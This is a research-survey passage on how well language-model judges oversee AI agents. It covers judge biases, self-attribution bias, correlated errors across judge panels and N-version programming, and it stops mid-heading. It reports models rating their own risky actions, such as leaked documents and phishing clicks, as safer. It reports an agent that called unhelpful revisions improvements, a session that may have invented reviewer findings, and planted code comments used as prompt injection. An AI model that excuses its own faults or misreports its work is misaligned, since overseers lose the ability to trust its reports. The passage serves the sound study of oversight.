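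Across 12 biases, that share was 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was lower for three models from 2025, at 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.3% for o4-mini. Some biases were much stronger than average. Length alone misled o4-mini in 30.5% of cases, and attractive formatting misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 22.1%.

These shares include chance changes, since nobody subtracted the verdicts that would change if the same judgment were simply repeated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 21 points. A judge's accuracy on unaltered answers is a poor guide to how well its verdicts hold up when the answers are altered. Two small scoring models built on Llama 3.1 each judged 83% of the original pairs correctly, but the alterations reversed 11.4%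 of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

### Same wording, different substance

A judge can be stable because it overlooks differences, in which case it would pass the wording test but fail the fact test. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which judges were insensitive both to edits that should not matter and to edits that should.

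In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) ran the fact test on mathematical reasoning. They took 450 step-by-step solutions in which human annotators had marked every step as correct. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. In the first experiment, judges saw the earlier steps and the altered one, and decided whether it followed. In the second, they saw the whole solution and had to name the faulty step, if there was one. The same judges also reviewed the untouched solutions.

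| Judge | One step: catch rate | One step: false rejections | Whole solution: catch rate | Whole solution: false rejections | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

All three models date from 2025. Their high catch rates for whole solutions came with many false rejections, partly because a long solution gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm. The median solution had 13 steps, and a judge with a 4% chance of a false alarm at each step would reject about 41% of correct solutions of that length, if the alarms were independent.

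o4-mini also flagged some of the altered solutions by luck, reporting a fault but pointing to the wrong step in about a quarter of all altered solutions. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* scores judges by the reason they give, because a judge can easily flag faulty work for the wrong reason.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on longer and less tidy work, the runs of research agents that search for sources and write reports. A language model inserted one fault into a copy of each run or report, changing nothing else. Two annotators confirmed that the copy contained the fault and the original did not. This produced 472 pairs. Fourteen judges scored the original and the copy separately, from 1 to 5 on several criteria. A judge succeeded if it gave the original the higher average. The table gives the success rates of five of the judges.

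| Judge | Faults in reasoning (140 pairs) | Faults in tool use (132 pairs) | Faults in the final report (200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |

No judge reached 55% in any of the three groups. These percentages don't measure how often the judges noticed the fault, because equal scores counted as failures. A judge might notice one bad step in a long run and still not lower the score from 4 to 3. The originals could also contain other faults, which would lower both scores. The results do show that an overall score responds weakly to a single fault, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses such scores to choose between runs.

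Judges did better when they scored one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate on faults in the agent's process rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. These judges were shown the edited step directly, but a team that doesn't know where a fault is would have to score every step and accept the extra false alarms. Scoring whole runs or reports worked better, though, for faults that emerge only over a longer stretch, such as a report that drifts away from the question.

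The judge's instructions can also make a large difference. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk where a program inserts a fault into one step of a correct run. A judge with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, caught every fault of four types when told to check each step, and rejected none of 100 clean runs. When it saw only the request and the final reply, it could not tell those faulty runs from clean ones, because the faults did not change the reply. The result shows that even a small model can find faults reliably when each step is easy to check, though a support desk is much simpler than open-ended research.

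### Swapped numbers and missing checks

The kind of fault explains much of the difference between these results. In *C²-Faith*, one altered step replaced "5! = 120" with "4! = 24". The new equation is true but doesn't follow from the previous step, and a judge can see this by comparing the two lines. o4-mini caught 93.1% of the steps in which only a number had changed and 81.1% of moderate rewrites, which changed more of the wording but still read naturally (there were only 37 of these). The steps it caught also contained more mathematical symbols than those it missed.

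An unsupported claim leaves no such mismatch. Suppose a report states that a battery lasts ten years and cites a source that discusses only its price. The judge has to find the source in the transcript and read all of it to establish that nothing there supports the claim. In *Time to REFLECT*, GPT-5.4 gave the faulty run a lower score in 10 of 11 cases where the agent had used the wrong tool, but in only 20 of 54 where a claim had no support in the retrieved sources.

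Missing work is even harder to detect, because every remaining line can be correct. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. The average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could see the full solution and the deleted steps, though this is a model's rating, not a human's. The shop's agent left a similar gap when it ran only 12 of the 140 tests.

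A swapped number can also be hard to catch when the correct value appears much earlier in the text. If a user asks for figures from 2012 and the agent searches for 2021 many pages later, the judge has to compare the search with the original request. *Time to REFLECT* groups such wrong values with dropped constraints and irrelevant results. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest success rate on that group, 59.7%.

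Later models may already be better at detecting unsupported claims. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, gpt-6-sol had the source text in its input and missed few of the faulty answers, partly because it rejected more answers overall, whether or not they were faulty.

### When checking means solving the problem again

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 with one multiplication. Other answers take about as much work to check as to find. If an agent reports that a shop charged no customer twice last year, the judge has to go through the orders again to confirm it.

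Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied how the ability to solve a problem affects the ability to judge answers to it. They had 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open ones, answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning and judge one another's answers. Judges often worked out their own solution and compared it with the one under review, so mistakes in their own solution led to wrong judgments. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake. Judges also accepted fewer correct answers as problems became harder.

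The catch rate depended more on which model had written the answer. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the stronger model's errors were not confined to harder questions. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make visible slips, while stronger models more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

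So a catch rate measured on one agent may not apply to its successor. Suppose the shop's first agent gets 30% of its changes wrong and the judge catches 68% of those, so about 10 of every 100 changes are faulty and still reach customers. A better agent gets only 10% wrong, but the judge catches just 17% of those, so about 8 faulty changes reach customers, nearly as many as before.

Models that are better at solving problems are usually better judges too. On medium-difficulty problems, judging improved steadily with solving ability, but on hard mathematical problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. Current models can solve many of the problems these judges failed on, so neither the 65% nor the 17% is a permanent limit. The gap between judge and agent is likely to matter for longer, because agents are improving too.

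*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found the same dependence in business and finance. Professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 questions in mathematics and reasoning. Experts graded 1,200 answers from six language models. In one experiment, judge models had to pick the correct answer from a pair, using their own answer to the question as a guide. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it could not.

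### What a reference answer adds

A reference answer, a known good answer that the judge receives along with the work, can turn the task from solving a problem into comparing two texts. Krumdick and colleagues found that an answer written by an expert improved every judge they tested, mostly on the questions the judge could not answer itself. With such a reference, Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than the much larger GPT-4o could without one.

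*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges, each given the reference answer. The best, Microsoft's Phi-4, agreed with the answer key on 89.55% of verdicts across eight sets of questions, writing at most ten tokens (short pieces of text) per verdict. Top judges reached 92% to 97% on mathematics, where they often only had to check whether two numbers matched. These figures are raw agreement rates, however. One of the two models that supplied the answers being judged got 95% of one mathematics set right, so a judge that accepted all of that model's answers would also have scored well on them.

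*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured the benefit with balanced accuracy, a fairer statistic. On 500 pairs of answers, a judge scored 64.5% without help, 85.2% with the relevant background knowledge, and 91.9% with the reference answer instead. Part of the gain from the reference answer was almost automatic, because a correct answer in that test repeated the reference.

The reference answer has to be right, and language models are a risky source. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the experts was 0.69 with expert references, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references.

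However, judges don't always follow a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with different answers and told judges to grade against them. The judges often didn't when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. The swapped references were artificial, but real ones can also conflict with a judge's training. If the shop has an unusual refund rule, a judge that has been given the rule may still mark an agent's correct answer as wrong because most shops have a different one.

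References also work badly when a task has many good answers, as most agent tasks do. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that a reference summary could lead a judge to reject correct sentences in another summary, although the increase in these rejections was significant under only one of two scoring methods. Similarly, an engineer's own repair of the discount bug would be a poor reference if the judge rejected every repair that changed different lines.

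## Judging work in the session that produced it

When the shop's agent reports that it has fixed the discount bug, the developer can easily get a second opinion from the same model. The developer can stay in the session and ask, "How likely is it that this patch is correct, from 0 to 10?", or open a new session, paste in the patch and ask the same question. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its responses, are the same in both cases, but the text around the patch is different.

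A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show which turns came from the user and which from the model. If the developer asks for a review in the same session, the patch is in one of the model's own turns, after the steps that led to it. In a new session, the patch is part of the user's turn. People call both self-review, although the second is more like a review by a colleague with exactly the same training and no memory of the work.

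### One patch, three formats

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured how much this difference matters. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model itself took it. They compared three formats. In the same-turn format, the model writes a patch and rates it in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asks for a rating. The baseline is the fresh-context format, in which a user presents the patch in a new conversation.

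The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (though the paper lists eleven names), including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In one task, models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, and rated how correct the patches were. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, and used the projects' own tests to determine whether a patch was correct.

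In a fresh context, GPT-5's ratings separated its working patches from its faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means the ratings put a working and a faulty patch in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in a fresh context, 8 times in 100 in the previous-turn format and 11 times in 100 in the same-turn format.

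The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of faulty patches more than its ratings of working ones. Raising every rating by the same amount would have left the AUROC unchanged.

In a second task, on security, the researchers planted comments in the code that posed as a maintainer's notes and asked for unsafe practices, such as insecure database queries. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted instructions, so every approval was a mistake. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that the judge had written it. The set contained no safe patches, so the researchers couldn't measure whether false rejections also changed.

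The computer-use tasks involved phishing emails, fake virus warnings and a simulated office in which an agent could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a real leak a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when it gave the score after taking the action itself. Such reversals were uncommon, but the opposite reversals were five to ten times rarer. The 2025 workshop paper *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* had already found that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

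Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it rated the risk of code did not consistently change the bias. The bias weakened in some cases with longer reasoning, possibly because the conversation then looked less like one the model would have produced itself.

### Why tests on other models' work miss the effect

Researchers usually test judges on a fixed set of items so that every judge scores the same work. To test the previous-turn format this way, they insert a patch by another model or a person into the judge's own turn, as if the judge had written it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches under these conditions, its AUROC was 0.99 in both self-attributed formats.

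That result comes from a different judge than the 0.89 and 0.92, which GPT-5 scored on its own patches. But Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate one another's patches, and ratings rose most when a model judged its own. They conclude that models recognise their own output, though the study doesn't establish how. The pattern also rules out the simpler explanation that a follow-up question just leads to gentler ratings, since that should have raised the ratings of every model's patches.

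Suppose a software shop plans to have its agent review its own patches, and first tests the agent on 200 patches written by other models. Faulty patches rarely score above 6, so the shop decides to merge anything that scores 7 or more. If the agent rates its own faulty patches two points too high, those that deserve a 5 or 6 will score 7 or 8 and be merged. The test could not have revealed this because it included none of the agent's own patches.

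In some tasks, the bias also appears when a model judges work it didn't produce. In one set of 200 computer-use scenarios, the judges had generated none of the actions, but their ratings still shifted when the actions were presented as their own. The bias was weaker and varied more between models with fixed essays and multiple-choice questions.

Khullar and colleagues describe their tasks and prompts as simple. They did not study agents that work over many turns, or long transcripts that software has shortened, and they had few cases in which a model took an extremely harmful action without prompting. We therefore don't know how large the bias would be after the shop's agent had worked for six hours.

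Readers raised further doubts in the online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*. One asked whether the bias comes from the work that led up to the patch or just from having the patch in the conversation twice. Another noticed that nearly all the judges rated GPT-5's patches no higher than those of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano, and wondered how informative the correctness ratings are. An AUROC of 0.99 is also far better than most judges achieve on subtle faults, so these faulty patches may have been easy to recognise.

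### The self-correction blind spot

Earlier work had found a similar gap in how models correct mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own reply and let the model continue. The blind spot compares how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's reply) / (success rate when it is in the user's message)

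A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Some of the errors were as simple as a wrong answer to 1 + 1. The models could correct the same errors when a user appeared to have made them, so lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

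Tsui traced the blind spot to training data. Popular sets of example conversations contain almost no answers with an error followed by a correction. Training a small Llama model further on 5,306 examples, many of which contained such corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%.

Tsui found that models trained to reason at length had a small or even negative blind spot, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that reasoning didn't reliably help. These findings may not conflict, because Tsui measured whether a model corrects itself while it is still writing, without being asked for a verdict. A model that has learned to backtrack in the middle of an answer may still be lenient when a user asks it to rate the finished answer.

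The 64.5% also applies only to inserted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models as new input in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest, or may have overlooked them again.

### What a label changes

Khullar and colleagues tested whether telling a judge "You wrote this" is enough to make it lenient. In fresh contexts containing insecure patches, they told the judge that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about authorship. A model's average ratings under these three prompts typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The previous-turn and same-turn formats shifted ratings much more.

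Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten models choose 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a character, from a shared list of 200. Because the models wrote no text, a judge couldn't recognise an author by style. The same models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. When nothing was labelled as the judge's own work or someone else's, the judges' apparent preference for their own selections disappeared once the analysis accounted for selection quality and judge strictness, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

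The researchers then labelled selections as the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. Judges scored the same selections 0.43 points higher when they were labelled as their own, and which model had actually chosen them made no significant difference. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

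These results are more similar than they look. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale, and the half-point shift in Khullar and colleagues' study is 5% of the range of a 0-to-10 scale. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, or 2% of the range, and slightly lowered the score for feasibility. Chae and colleagues had thousands of ratings, enough to detect an effect that Khullar and colleagues could reasonably call small compared with the effect of conversation format.

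The tasks may explain some of the remaining difference. A label could sway a judge deciding whether a set of story ingredients is original, because the judge has little else to base its decision on, whereas an insecure database query contains a definite flaw. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed an earlier verdict that the prompt attributed either to the model itself or to a different one. Across seven sets of 500 items, most of them with definite answers, its final accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between the two attributions. On moral questions, by contrast, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models were substantially more likely to endorse a judgment when the prompt presented it as their own earlier one.

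This fits the idea that labels matter most where there is no clear right answer, but the studies also used different models and measures. A small rise in a score changes a verdict only if the score was already near the threshold, so a label can move ratings without affecting accuracy much. Chae and colleagues say they have not tested tasks with verifiable answers. The explanation remains a plausible guess until someone varies the task and keeps everything else the same. The shop can easily leave the author's name out of the prompt, but that won't make up for asking the question in the agent's own session.

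### Does a fresh session find more errors?

Ratings show how lenient a judge is, but developers usually want a list of errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether reviewing work in a fresh session produces a better list. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 30 artifacts, split evenly between code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five inserted errors, 150 in total. The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions.

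In the table, precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match an inserted error, and recall is the share of inserted errors that the reviewer finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Song calculated F1 for each artifact and averaged the results, so the last column differs slightly from what the formula gives for the averages in the table.

| Review | What the reviewer could read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
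|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Single self-review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

These figures come from the corrected second version of the paper. A fresh review did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead of 1.5 points over a single self-review was not significant (p = 0.26), and neither was its lead over the fresh reviewer that also saw the request (p = 0.057).

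The first version had reported that the fresh review had a significant lead over all three, but it tested only the first of the three runs, in which the fresh review scored 37.2%. The fresh review scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs and came first in neither, although the first version stated that the ranking held in every run.

Song also excluded one of the three self-review runs after an audit. The session that managed the experiment had copied the reviewers' findings into result files without keeping the raw output. For the excluded run, 92% of the finding descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that wrote those files. A script that only saved a model's output would not normally contain the findings in its code. The session may have pasted in real findings, or it may have edited or invented them, and nobody can tell which without the raw output.

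The excluded run scored 19.4%, the lowest of the three self-reviews, so including it made self-review look worse. With that run included, the fresh review would have been significantly better than all the alternatives. Song says the remaining runs have not been verified as clean.

The fresh reviews and self-reviews also differed in more than the session. The artifacts and self-reviews were in Korean, while the fresh reviews were in English. English may help the model reason, but the program that matched findings to errors used Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit. Song notes in the later study of cross-model review, which reuses these records, that the fresh reviewer and the self-reviewer also differed in whether they could see the original request.

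Self-attribution hardly mattered here but mattered a lot for Khullar and colleagues, perhaps partly because the models were asked different questions. A model asked for a single rating can be lenient by giving a high one, but a model asked to list errors will usually list some. The single self-reviews contained more findings per artifact than the fresh reviews (5.6 against 4.5), so these reviewers weren't reluctant to criticise. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code recommends review in a fresh context because the model won't be biased toward code it has just written, but also warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work. Self-reviewers can do this too, and reject too much correct work.

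### What the conversation is good for

Another possible reason for the small difference is that the old conversation contains useful information. Suppose the shop's developer mentions early in the session that staff may use a discount code twice, but the agent forgets this and blocks every second use. A fresh reviewer who sees only the patch would find nothing wrong, while one who can also read the conversation might notice the mistake.

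Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured this with 47 public design documents. The study added nine defects to each document, three of each of three kinds, and wrote a scripted conversation in which a developer and a model supposedly drafted it. Two fresh sessions of the same Claude Opus model then reviewed each document. One session saw only the document, while the other also saw the conversation, which the prompt presented as that session's own earlier exchange.

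| Kind of defect | Found with the document only | Found with the conversation too |
|---|---|---|
| A decision missing from the document | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| A conflict with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| A defect visible in the document itself | 88.4% | 87.5% |

The 0.2% in the middle row is partly a result of the design, because Farrag discarded any such defect that a reader could find from the document alone. The first row had no such filter, and there a reader with the conversation found roughly one more missing decision per document. The benefit largely remained when the conversation was about five times as long. However, every agreement in the conversation was explicit and appeared once, whereas people in real sessions change their minds.

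The reviewer in the bottom row had not written the document and was only told in the prompt that the exchange was its own. Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias to be weakest under these conditions, so the result doesn't show that reading one's own conversation does no harm. Farrag notes that a comparison with the real author in the original session has yet to be made.

The developer can therefore start a new session and give it a list of the requirements, without the agent's arguments for its own solution. Anthropic's recommended reviewer works this way and sees only the changed code and the criteria the code has to meet. The list has to be complete, though. If the agent writes it and leaves out the rule about staff discounts, the reviewer will miss the same fault as before.

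### What stays the same

A new session removes the turn structure that marks the work as the model's own and, unless someone passes it along, the reasoning behind it. This seems to remove most of the leniency. Khullar and colleagues found little sign that models in fresh contexts rated their own patches more generously than other models' patches.

The new session still has the same weights. If the model wrongly believes that a function rounds prices down, the copy that reviews the code will believe it too. Tsui's low figures for models' own errors suggest that this is a large part of the problem, since models also missed most of the errors they had missed in their own replies when given them as new input.

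The reviewer may also have the same evidence as the author. Song used fresh sessions to review the draft of *Cross-Context Review*. The first found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that contradicted the results tables, a contradiction that a careful reader can find in the text alone. It missed invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references, which a later session found when it concentrated on the references. After both reviews, the published first version still claimed that its ranking held in all three runs and cited figures that do not appear in Tsui's paper.

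In longer runs, the same lack of evidence can mislead a judge again and again. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent repeatedly revised its work, and simulated users it could not reach determined whether each revision helped. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the cycles brought no measured gain or made things worse. A stronger arrangement added a judge that read the full work, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. Of the changes this judge accepted, 44% made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

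This pilot was small and did not compare a fresh copy with the agent's own session, so it can't show how much self-attribution contributed. But on a task where the work contained everything needed to verify success, the same judge no longer accepted changes that brought no gain.

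## Whether a different model is a more independent judge

A fresh copy of the agent's model shares the agent's false beliefs. A different model may share many of them too, because developers train their models with similar methods on much of the same public text.

### Two judges that miss the same faults

Suppose the shop sends every change to two judges and rejects it if either one objects. If each judge missed 30% of the faulty changes and their misses were independent, only 9% of the faulty changes (30% × 30%) would get through.

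To allow for shared mistakes, give a judge a score of 1 when it misses a fault and 0 when it catches one. Each judge's score has a mean of m and a variance of m(1 − m). The probability that both miss is the average of the two scores multiplied together, which equals the product of the means plus the covariance. The covariance here is the correlation r times the variance, so:

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

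With m = 30% and r = 0.6, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.216, so about 22% of faulty changes get past both judges. Of 100 faulty changes, the first judge misses 30. An independent second judge would catch 21 of those, but one with r = 0.6 catches only about 8. When r = 1, the formula reduces to m, and the second judge catches none of the faulty changes the first one missed.

Two judges' misses can be correlated even if the judges share no false beliefs, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the faults are hard, each judge misses 10% of the easy faults and 50% of the hard ones, and the judges err independently within each group. Both judges will miss the same 13% of all faults, which gives a correlation (r) of about 0.19 between their misses. Using a different judge of similar ability can't remove that part of the correlation, but it might remove a shared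 misconception.

Under this rule, judges that are more independent also reject more correct changes. If each judge rejects 10% of correct changes, two independent judges together reject 19% of them, while two with a correlation of 0.6 reject about 14%.

### A precedent from the 1980s

Engineers had already tried to get independence by using separate authors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. The method's promised reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

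In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. All 27 were right on more than 99% of the million, and six never failed.

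But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. Programs from different universities shared faults, and these were often subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of those angles. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it was useless.

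*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. These programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three.

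Voting among programs helps more when different models wrote them. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when one model wrote all five.

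### How similar models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) therefore measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, HELM (71 models) and Hugging Face (349 models).

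When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random. Part of the gap may arise because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

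Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for a shared developer. Shared errors are a problem for a judge that solves the task itself and compares answers, because it accepts any wrong answer that matches its own. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the resulting scores were too high for models less accurate than that one, especially those from the same developer, and too low for more accurate ones.

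*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for accuracy in another way. Its measure, CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but chance agreement is the level expected from independent models with the same accuracy as those being compared.

If two models each get 90% of four-option questions right and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so they will agree on about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 87%, CAPA is (87 − 81.3) / (100 − 81.3), or about 0.30. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a near tie doesn't count as a complete disagreement.

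Goel and colleagues then had nine open models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them by this measure, and this held after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Across 130 models, those from different developers made more similar mistakes the more capable they were. These are correlations, so they don't establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

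### How many votes a panel is worth

If n judges vote and the average correlation between their errors is r, the variance of the average vote is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be with independent judges. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Two judges with a correlation of r = 0.6 are equivalent to 1.25 independent votes. As more judges with the same correlation join, that number approaches 1/r, so a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 1.7 independent votes.

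Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families (groups of related models, usually from one developer). The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority opinion of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel.

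Kohli found that item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel. But many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. In a test on pairs of chatbot answers, the panel was much more accurate but still had only 2.0 effective votes.

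Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap heavily. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two answers in 400 pairs. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different developers, and each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs. Their average error correlation was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. By the joint-miss formula, two judges with that correlation that each err on 8% of pairs would both err on about 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

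Errors by leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different developers did better without the others, at 93.3%, because the small models made many more errors, even though those errors were more independent.

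Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. The 21 configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel beat each individual judge. Some configurations apparently differed only in their prompt, which would help explain the high correlation within families.

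A majority vote can also overrule a correct minority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a set of legal questions and found that at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the majority answer was correct on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so their shared mistake often became the majority answer.

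The effective number of votes describes averages, but a panel that uses a veto, like the minority veto on student feedback, can gain from a single dissenting judge. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), a search for mathematical proofs, a Gemini judge approved three of twelve claimed solutions to open problems, and a GPT judge rejected all three. This is weak evidence for diversity, because no judge other than Gemini approved any of the twelve, and a judge that rejected everything would have blocked the same three.

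### One agent and three reviewers

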